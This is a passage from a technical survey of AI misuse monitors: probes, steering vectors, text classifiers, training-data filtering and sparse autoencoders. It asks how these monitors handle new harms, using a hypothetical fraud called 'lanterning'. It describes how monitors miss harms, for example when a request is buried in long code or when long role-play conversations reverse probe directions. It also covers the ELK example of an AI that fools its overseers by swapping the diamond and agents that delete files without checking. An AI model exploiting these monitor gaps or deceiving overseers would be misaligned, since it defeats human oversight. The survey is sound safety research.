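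DPO protected least against cybercrime when it was trained on cybercrime. In Qwen2.5-14B, this training gave no protection. The model helped with 38.3% of cybercrime requests, compared with 37.3% without any safeguard, while training on physical harm lowered the figure to 28.4%. The smaller number of training pairs may be part of the reason. The category also meant different things in training and testing. The training examples had to involve a privacy violation as well as cybercrime, while the test requests were about breaking into computer systems. A developer who trained on "cybercrime" and assumed the safeguard covered it would have been wrong.

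Training with DPO on 1,500 pairs drawn from many kinds of harm lowered the three Llama figures to 24.9% for cybercrime, 14.7% for physical harm and 3.6% for toxicity. This mixture was the safer choice because it matched or nearly matched the best specialised training in all three categories.

Contrastive and probe-based steering had little effect, so there was little to transfer to new harms. In the two larger models, neither changed any figure by more than five points, even for the category it was trained on. Weak steering may be part of the reason, since Guan and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 regardless of the length of each model's activations. But stronger steering didn't reliably help. At one layer of Llama, a contrastive vector four times as long raised the share of harmful answers from 38.8% without steering to 61.8%.

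One advantage of flow steering for a new harm is that it needs few examples. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, it lowered harmful answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 35% to 27.4%, while DPO lowered them only to 33.5%. DPO was ahead once both methods had 1,000 pairs, and with all 5,406 it reached 0.3%, while flow steering stayed at about 26%. Flow steering could therefore serve as a stopgap while a developer collects more data, though it lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by an average of four points.

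All of these harms were familiar to the models, which had already had safety training. The experiment shows how well a safeguard extends to a category of harm missing from its own examples, but it doesn't directly test harms missing from the model's training data.

### Probes compared with text monitors

Guan and colleagues also compared probes with text monitors, using responses from Qwen2.5-32B. They trained four probes and one text monitor on the same 20,000 labelled responses, and added Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety model with 4 billion parameters, to the comparison. The table shows the two text monitors and the two most useful probes. One probe averages the activations of all tokens. The other, a rolling probe, averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers set the thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on a separate sample.

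| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The trained text monitor caught as many harmful responses as the rolling probe with about one thirtieth of the false alarms, even though the gap in AUROC looks small. The sample used to set the thresholds contained only 51 safe responses, far too few to estimate a 1% false-alarm rate precisely. The rolling probe did use far less compute. It needed about 4.5 million arithmetic operations per exchange, while Qwen3Guard needed about 3.4 trillion, roughly 760,000 times as many.

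The monitors had not seen the test responses before, but the test was not designed to include new kinds of harm. In a further test, under slightly less familiar conditions, the researchers took responses from another model, Qwen3-4B, and ran them through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations. The averaging probe's AUROC dropped to 0.784 and the rolling probe's to 0.887, while the trained text monitor still scored 0.955 and Qwen3Guard 0.916. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the probes also processed Qwen3-4B's reasoning and the text monitors did not. Still, the probes' AUROC fell more than the text monitors' did, even though the kinds of harm had not changed.

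Probes can outperform text monitors when they have enough examples of the harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe is more elaborate than a linear probe because it carries information forward from earlier tokens, and it was trained on over a million labelled segments of AI agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Each monitor's threshold allowed alarms on at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions.

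Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that each additional category of harm needs its own training data, and nobody has a million labelled examples of a fraud that appeared last week. Developers can give a text monitor a written description of the new fraud, but Alfano and colleagues consider building a probe that accepts a new policy this way an open problem.

### Concepts formed from context

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on everything in the conversation so far. If a user explains how lanterning works, the model may form a temporary concept of it.

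Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), gave familiar words new relationships to see whether this happens. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, then wandered from each word to a neighbouring one and recorded the words they passed. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list, without any description of the grid. The researchers averaged each word's recent activations and measured how far apart neighbouring words were:

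E = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs

Here xᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose "apple" is next to "car", "car" is next to "bird", and each word's activation is a single number. If the activations are 0, 5 and 1, E is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, E falls to (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The model could also lower E by giving every word the same activation, but the words' activations stayed distinct.

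As the list grew, E fell and the activations formed a recognisable grid. Shortly after E reached its minimum, the model got much better at predicting which words could come next. Earlier layers still represented the old meanings. When the words were arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

Old meanings persisted more when the words already had a strong structure. When the researchers shuffled the order of the days of the week, the usual circle of days still dominated the activations. The model learned to follow the new order even though that order appeared in weaker directions, at right angles to the old circle.

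That result is a problem for a probe trained in advance, because nothing in its training would lead it to put weight on directions that acquired their meaning halfway through a conversation. A user's explanation of lanterning might move the word's activation towards an existing direction for fraud, and the probe would then work. It might equally create a new arrangement that the probe doesn't detect, or change only layers that the probe doesn't read. The experiment used arbitrary positions on a grid, not harmful meanings, so it can't show which is more likely.

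A model may also form a concept without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models had trouble applying new meanings even when their activations encoded them, and that the best closed reasoning models at the time were also unreliable. This limits the danger somewhat, because a model that can't reason about the new fraud can't do much to improve it, though it could still write the friendly message that accompanies the gift.

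### Directions that change during a conversation

A conversation can also reverse what an existing direction indicates. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then placed the same kinds of question at different points in a conversation and calculated

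margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of false answer)

If the factual answer scores 2 and the false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5, and the probe ranks the false answer as more factual.

In the simplest test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The factuality probe's margin became negative, as did that of a similar probe trained on ethical questions. These probes may have learned only to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained new factuality probes with opposite-day examples included, so that they had to identify facts whichever answer was expected.

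Longer conversations reversed those probes too. In one, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe ranked false answers about chakras above factual ones, while its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to zero, but it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. A developer who tested the probe only on general questions during the conversation would have found nothing wrong.

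Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, not changing its beliefs. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped with each speaker. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Asking the model to criticise its earlier answers partly restored the chakra scores. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to them.

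Changing the threshold can't fix a reversal, because harmful cases would still score below harmless ones. Other changes of setting are easier to handle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) moved a truth probe from plain text to chat format and found that it still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B. All the scores had shifted, but the probe's direction still worked, so a new threshold would be enough.

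The effect of steering can reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues added a vector that normally made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the vector made "no" more likely. After a conversation about consciousness, it worked roughly as intended, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

How far this applies to harm is uncertain. The ethics probe reversed on opposite day, but the researchers tested only factuality in the longer conversations. They studied few conversations and chose some because they were dramatic. They also measured factuality after the answer had been given, so it is unclear whether the changed representation caused the model's behaviour. For lanterning, the worrying case would be a user who spends an hour planning a marketing campaign with the model before mentioning the gift. A probe trained on single requests has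 never been tested on activations from a conversation like that.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Lampinen and colleagues got similar reversals when they replayed scripts that other models had written, so a developer can reuse a set of long conversations. The developer would insert the same harmful and harmless requests at several points in them and check whether the probe still ranks the requests correctly.

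## Are new threats where the gaps matter most?

Lanterning is a hypothetical type of fraud, but it fits a general argument that safeguards built on a model's internal concepts fail most often on threats nobody has seen before. If so, these safeguards are weakest where developers have had the least time to prepare other defenses.

### The argument and its support

The argument's first premise is that new threats are rare in training data. This is true by definition for a harm that appears after training ends, although its ingredients may be common, as gifts, contracts and refund forms are. Developers can also make an old harm rare on purpose by filtering training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text, and says future filters will target individual harms.

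The next step in the argument is that rare concepts tend to lack clean directions. Merullo and colleagues measured this for facts such as capital cities, not for harms, and did not vary how common those facts were. They also raised the possibility that directions for common concepts are just easier to find with current methods. Li and colleagues did vary how common a harm was, but only for toxic text in a small model. Applying the claim to a new fraud or weapon is therefore an inference.

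Few labelled examples of a new harm exist in its first days, but how much this shortage matters depends on the concept. In Wu and Wei's experiments, a probe for general harm needed far fewer examples than one for policy violations.

The claim that safeguards transfer poorly has the most measurements supporting it, but nearly all of them involve harms the model already knew. Safeguards could transfer even more poorly to harms the model doesn't know.

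Together, these premises make it likely that a probe will do worse on a new threat than on a familiar one. Whether new threats matter most also depends on whether the model can help with them and how much damage they do.

### Ability without a concept of harm

A model can't design a nerve agent without representing some chemistry. More generally, a model with no concept of a harm probably can't cause that harm reliably. If so, monitoring that relies on the model's concepts would mostly miss harms the model has little ability to cause.

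This reply works best when the model lacks the concept entirely. A linear safeguard can also fail when the gap is much smaller. In the stars and constellations example, OLMo-7B usually answered correctly, although no single linear map controlled its answers.

The reply also treats the concept as one thing, but a model may separately represent how to do something, what will result, and that people count the result as harm. In one version of lanterning, accepting a gift gives the sender a claim on the recipient's later earnings. To write the contract's code, a model only needs to know how to program it. If the model can also predict that recipients will owe the sender money for years, it can help design the scheme well. Neither ability requires it to represent that people would call this exploitation, which is the judgement a harm probe is meant to detect.

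A monitor could look for the method or the result instead. A probe for contracts that claim someone's future earnings might work well, but a developer would have to hear about lanterning before training it.

The reply also applies only to harm that a model can cause reliably. An AI agent can delete a folder with one command and destroy something valuable without representing the loss.

There is some evidence that models can know about a risk but fail to recognise it in practice. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes tests based on 328 records of agents doing something risky in simulated tasks, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they were important. The models tested are now old and include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short, abstract description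 of each case, but 78% of the time on average when they read the full record. When they had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 13% of cases.

Every case in these tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13% doesn't show how agents behave in general. And the tests recorded answers and actions but not activations, so they don't show whether a probe would have caught the failures. A probe could still raise an alarm if the concept of risk is present in an agent's activations but doesn't affect its actions. It would have nothing to detect if the details of the task never activate the concept, even if the model could answer any question about the danger correctly.

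### What filtered models can still do

Removing a subject from the training data tests more directly whether a model that lacks the knowledge also lacks the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

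O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but relatively harmless knowledge. The original test is a poor measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not harm their general abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore with up to 300 million tokens of further training, which suggests that it was absent rather than hidden.

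So far, this supports the reply, since the models lacked an ability when the text that teaches it was filtered out of their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as the unfiltered one did, because the prompt supplied the information missing from their training.

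This open-book test mostly measured reading comprehension, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract at hand. It does not show that a filtered model could plan a laboratory procedure or work out why one had failed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a document with a search tool may gain little from the model. Still, skills such as reading and reasoning come from harmless text, and no filter for dangerous biology would remove them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the general point that safe data can support a harmful task even after complete filtering.

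O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to push its activations for dangerous text away from their original direction while keeping those for other text the same. The combined models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, so their activations must have distinguished dangerous biology from other subjects to some extent, despite the filtering. However, circuit breaking itself trains on dangerous text, so it could have created the distinction. O'Brien and colleagues left the internal workings of filtered models to later research.

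### Whether filtering weakens detection

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined the internals of models trained on filtered data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some were trained on data with individual medical tokens removed, and others on data with whole medical documents removed. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

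Linear probes could still tell medical tokens from other tokens in these models. They did only slightly worse than probes on unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. After training to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, the model whose medical tokens had been replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

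Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise a subject it has learned almost nothing about just by separating tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. To check this, they trained probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. Filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones, as the explanation predicts.

A monitor on such a model might therefore detect that a conversation had moved into the removed field, but not reliably distinguish a question about vaccines from one about weapons. This is an extrapolation, because Rathi and Radford's probes detected a topic rather than harm, but it matches the pattern in low-resource languages, where a coarse signal survived without the finer distinctions.

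The results for toxicity are different. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove it. A model can be rude without knowing anything precise, and may need examples of rudeness to learn what to avoid. Rathi and Radford give a more mechanical explanation, which is that toxic messages use words that also appear in harmless text, so the model can't recognise them as unfamiliar. The two explanations are compatible, but no one has tested either directly by filtering both scientific and toxic text from the same model's training data.

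If the mechanical explanation is right, how easily a probe detects a new threat depends on what the threat is made of. A request about a new poison, full of unfamiliar chemical names, would resemble the medical case, and a probe might at least detect that it is unusual. Lanterning would resemble toxicity, because it uses common words for a purpose that is new to the model. New threats that recombine ordinary things may therefore be the hardest to detect, and they are also the ones the model is most likely to be capable of.

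### When the model's concepts differ from ours

In all these cases, people have a concept that the model may lack, but the model could also describe the world with concepts that people lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this possibility with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks one whose predicted video people would approve of. Swapping the diamond for a fake would look just as good on video as protecting it.

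To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the swap in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training a "reporter", an added component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator finds where the AI represents the diamond's location and converts that into human terms.
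- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

Both give the same answers whenever people understand what happened, and those are the only cases developers can label reliably. They differ when a trick fools people, which is when the answer matters. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator because the simulator reproduces them.

A harm probe is a reporter too small to simulate a person by itself, but the model may already have a direction for "people would object to this", and that direction would fit the labels as well as one for actual harm. The difference hardly matters for a familiar harm, but it matters for lanterning because a labeller who reads a request before any victims have complained may see only a generous gift.

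Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, because translating one concept should be simpler than simulating a person. But they objected that translation gets more complicated the further the model's concepts are from ours. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the model stores what is at each point in space. The reporter then has to search those points for the diamond. If the model represented only atoms or fields, the search would be longer still. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, which is a very short translation, so it works only if the model's concepts are already close to ours.

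They call this problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to model the world. One of their examples is an AI that forecasts society using principles that never refer to individuals' preferences or beliefs. Such a model might predict how a fraud would spread without a variable for what each victim loses.

The report shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is common. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and check whether a proposed solution still works. They thought a deep mismatch in physics was unlikely, and worried more about messy internal concepts that match no human abstraction. They could not say whether finding the right correspondence made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

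### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has proposed a more hopeful view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different systems, including people and neural networks, will learn similar concepts because the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. *Natural Abstractions*, an exposition and critique of this research, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs have no predictable effect on the mouse, but the cat's position and direction do, so any system in the mouse's place would benefit from tracking them.

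Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one system's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose that two systems make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each system has variables that account for everything the two parts have in common. One system's variable Λ is a natural latent if

X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and

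Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Temperature is an example of a natural latent. When a gas has settled to one temperature, two separate portions of it each reveal that temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. Any variable that a second system uses to explain what the two portions have in common must capture all the information they share. That information includes the temperature, so the variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee, and that approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee.

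The theorem is of limited use for monitoring. It guarantees that some function translates the concept, but that function may not be a weighted sum, so a linear probe could still fail. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents do not exist for every pair of observations. Finally, the theorem applies only if the two systems agree in their predictions, and a model that finished training before lanterning appeared will not predict the same events as investigators who have studied it.

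The three things a model may represent also differ in how natural they are likely to be. In the example of the subscription hidden in a gift's small print, either half of the seller's records would show that customers keep paying for something they never use, but not that regulators would later ban the practice. So the result of the practice could be a natural latent over those records, but the practice's status as a recognised harm could not. A model could learn about the ban from later news reports and court rulings, which would mention it many times, but for a new threat nobody has written these yet. Wentworth has likewise been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

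The evidence on whether different systems learn the same concepts is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* notes that researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, even though it learned by playing against itself. But the paper also cites an experiment in which networks with the same design, trained on the same algebra problems in the same order, learned different representations. There may also be many very similar natural abstractions, so a model's nearest concept to "harmful" could be something slightly different, such as "illegal" or "alarming".

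Wentworth and Lorell also cite work suggesting that neural networks converge on a common representation as they improve (the Platonic representation hypothesis). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's size even without real convergence. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall arrangement disappeared, but local agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove the trend because it was applied to the best match among many layers. Whether networks converge overall is therefore still an open question.

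Even strong convergence might come from shared training data, since most current models learn from similar human text and images. A monitor for familiar harms would benefit from the convergence whatever its cause. But if the convergence depends on human text, it gives no reason to expect models to have concepts for new harms that people have not yet written about.

### The case for putting familiar harms first

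The strongest challenge to a focus on new threats is that familiar ones are far more common. A rough way to compare them is

damage missed = attempts × share missed × average damage

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of 10,000 attempts at familiar harms, or 1,000, and 90% of 50 attempts at new harms, or 45. The missed new attempts do more total damage only if each does over 22 times as much, on average, as a missed familiar one. Nobody has published real numbers, but this made-up example shows that a much higher failure rate isn't enough to make new threats the larger problem.

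Probes also misjudge familiar harms. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained missed most of the requests in HarmBench, none of which was new to the models. In Gemma 3 4B, they also wrongly flagged 9% or 15% of ordinary, harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset, depending on which harmful examples the probes were trained on. A developer could do a lot of good by fixing these errors before worrying about lanterning.

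Nor is difficulty with new harms peculiar to probes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tested several text monitors on the three categories of harm that had got past Sangfor's monitor. The table gives their F1 scores in percent, alongside scores on Aegis, a general safety benchmark. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful cases caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

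| Text monitor | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling help | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, before updates | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 21.2 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.9 | 66.7 | 28.8 | 66.2 |
| Sangfor, after updates | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 88.5 |

Sangfor chose these categories because its own monitor had failed on them, so that monitor's low starting scores were expected. The other monitors' scores are more informative. YuFeng-XGuard scored about as well on two of the categories as it did on Aegis, so a category that is new to one monitor may not be new to another. The very low scores for territorial misinformation may reflect policy more than ability, since countries disagree about which territorial claims are false or harmful.

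Text monitors have trouble with established categories too. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 32,460 labelled examples in 15 categories and found that single monitors struggled to cover them all. They say this is because different harms need different dividing lines between safe and unsafe, which are hard to fit into one model.

Other results are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a text monitor that still flagged unsafe prompts on topics left out of its training. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. This may be because a request to copy a book, unlike most other harmful requests, doesn't sound dangerous. The test measured only whether the monitor flagged unsafe prompts, so a monitor that flagged too much would also have done well. The topics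 were also new only in the sense that they were missing from the monitor's training examples. Copyright, for example, is a common subject in ordinary text.

This evidence suggests that a monitor is more likely to miss a new threat than a familiar one, but familiar harms probably account for most of its failures. New threats deserve priority mainly when a single success could be disastrous, as with a pathogen, because how often they occur then matters little. The objection from ability is also strongest in these cases, since such weapons require precise knowledge that a model may lack. The objection is weaker if a user can supply that knowledge in the prompt and the model can reason well about it. The open-book test was too easy to measure how well a model can do this.

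How long a gap stays open also matters. Sangfor's automated system closed each of the three gaps in the table in about 16 hours. That is quick enough for requests about gambling, where each one that gets through does limited damage. But the system starts only after people have confirmed the problem and gathered at least 30 examples of it, which is too late to prevent a harm that takes only one successful request.

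## Ways to cover harms that have no ready-made concept

If a model already represents a new harm, the obvious fix is usually to retrain the probe on examples of that harm, as Sangfor did with its text monitor. Retraining can't start until somebody notices the harm, so researchers have also built tools that look for concepts nobody specified, describe activations in words, or flag activations unlike any seen before.

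### More varied training data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how far training data and probe design can extend what a probe can detect. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to monitor because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

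Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, such as prompts that placed a harmful request among whole repositories of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The averaging probably explains most of the difference. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and the 899,900 tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

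A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of long attacks. After it was also trained on long prompts, it missed 1.3%, and its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 1.2%. But the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

Changing how the probe combines its scores worked nearly as well as adding data. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Without training on any long prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, presumably because a few tokens in a million score high by accident.

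Adding the right kind of example to the training data doesn't guarantee success either. The selected probe missed 26% of conversations that turned malicious gradually, although it had been trained on some.

#### Sending uncertain cases to a text monitor

Text monitors cope better with unfamiliar input but cost far more to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave the probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and used a prompted language model only for scores between them:

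- score ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model
- score ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as harmful

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Some combinations beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

This arrangement covers a new harm only if the probe's score for it is uncertain. If the probe confidently scores a lanterning request as harmless, the request never reaches the text monitor, even if the developer has given that monitor a perfect description of the fraud. A developer could lower τ₁ or send a random sample of all traffic to the text monitor, but either change would reduce the savings.

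The experiments also covered a single subject. They varied the length and form of requests for a familiar kind of harm, so they support using broader data to catch familiar harms in unfamiliar settings. They did not test whether the same probes would catch a new type of cyberattack.

### Synthetic examples made by steering

When real examples are scarce, a developer can generate more, but a safety-trained model seldom produces the bad answers that a monitor has to learn from. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used steering to make a model produce such answers.

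One study examined four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document. For each fault, the researchers computed steering vectors from 128 pairs of good and bad answers, then steered OLMo-2-7B while it answered between 681 and 1,500 prompts. They trained a text classifier on the steered answers and real examples of good answers, then tested it on real answers, both good and bad. They trained a second classifier on bad answers that the model gave when prompted to do so.

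The best steered data produced a better classifier than the prompted data for three of the four faults, all but toxicity. But only 41 of 136 steering settings beat prompting. Deshpande and colleagues also compared at least 28 steering settings per fault with a single prompting run and reported the best setting, which favours steering. Even with that advantage, the best classifier for unfaithfulness reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 in the setup they examined most closely.

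Choosing the steering strength is difficult. Weak steering leaves the answers nearly normal, while strong steering makes them less coherent and more alike. Settings whose answers showed the fault most strongly tended to produce worse classifiers. The researchers recommend tuning for answers that balance the fault with coherence and variety, though this balance predicted the classifier's AUROC only moderately well.

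A larger model did not help. The 7-billion-parameter model achieved a significantly better balance in eight of 16 comparisons, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in two. However, the researchers trained classifiers only on the smaller model's answers, so they have not shown that smaller models produce better monitors. They also tested only two models, both from the same family.

Steering a model to generate examples of a harm requires a direction for that harm, which a model with no concept of it lacks. If the model has no concept of lanterning, a vector built from lanterning examples will capture whatever else they share, perhaps ordinary fraud. The method therefore only helps with harms the model already represents, where it can turn a few hundred examples into a few thousand. A developer who wants to train a probe on these examples should run the finished text through the unsteered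 model and record the activations from that pass. Activations recorded during generation would contain the steering vector, and the probe could learn to detect that.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these remedies start from a harm that the developer can name. Sparse autoencoders, which appeared earlier as a way to split activations into features, need no names or labels. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives their simplest form:

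f = ReLU(W₁·h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂·f + b₂

The first line turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, usually much longer than h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as ĥ by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. These directions are the columns of W₂, and together they form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights on activations from a large body of text to minimise

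loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) for poisoning, (0.6, 0.8) for medicine and (0, 1) for a third concept. The activation (3, 4) could be five units of medicine, or three of poisoning and four of the third concept. Both rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is 5λ for medicine alone and 7λ for the other combination, so training favours medicine alone. A probe along (1, 0) would give the same activation a poisoning score of 3.

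After training, a person or a language model reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and labels the feature. A developer may find a feature this way that nobody had thought to look for.

#### Results on known concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly against simpler methods on concepts that people can already name. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' features, so each one already had a feature that was supposed to match it. The competing methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

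| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Bad feature labels seem to account for much of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatically generated feature labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where asking the model to express the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations.

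Counting words nearly matched the better detectors, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to recognise from vocabulary. When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the F1 score of the autoencoder features at one layer fell from 0.77 to 0.28, while that of difference-of-means vectors fell from 0.92 to 0.71. A monitor for a rare harm would have to detect it in a similar or smaller share of texts.

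#### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such comparisons test the wrong use. In AxBench, someone names a concept and the method has to find or produce it, whereas in discovery the method has to identify the concept itself. For example, a researcher auditing a model for unfairness may want to know which concepts bias its decisions without having any candidates in mind. A probe can't identify those concepts, because a researcher has to name a concept before training a probe for it.

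The same approach could work for a new kind of fraud. A developer might compare conversations that led to complaints with ordinary ones and see which features are unusually strong in the first group. These might be an odd combination, such as features for gifts and for contract terms. This still works only if some victims have complained.

It also depends on the dictionary containing a relevant feature, and rare concepts are the least likely to have one. Suppose a feature for lanterning would reduce the loss by 1 wherever the concept occurs, but the concept occurs in one token in ten million. The feature then lowers the average loss by 0.0000001. Splitting an existing medicine feature into "surgery" and "drugs" might reduce the loss by only 0.01 each time, but on one token in a thousand. That lowers the average loss by 0.00001, a hundred times as much, so training uses a spare feature for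 the split.

A larger dictionary eventually includes features for rarer concepts, once it has covered the more common ones. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the thousandth most common concept is a thousand times rarer than the most common one, then covering concepts ten times as rare takes a dictionary about ten times as large. Adding training text about a harm would make it more frequent, but the developer would have to know about the harm to find that text.

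### Turning activations into text

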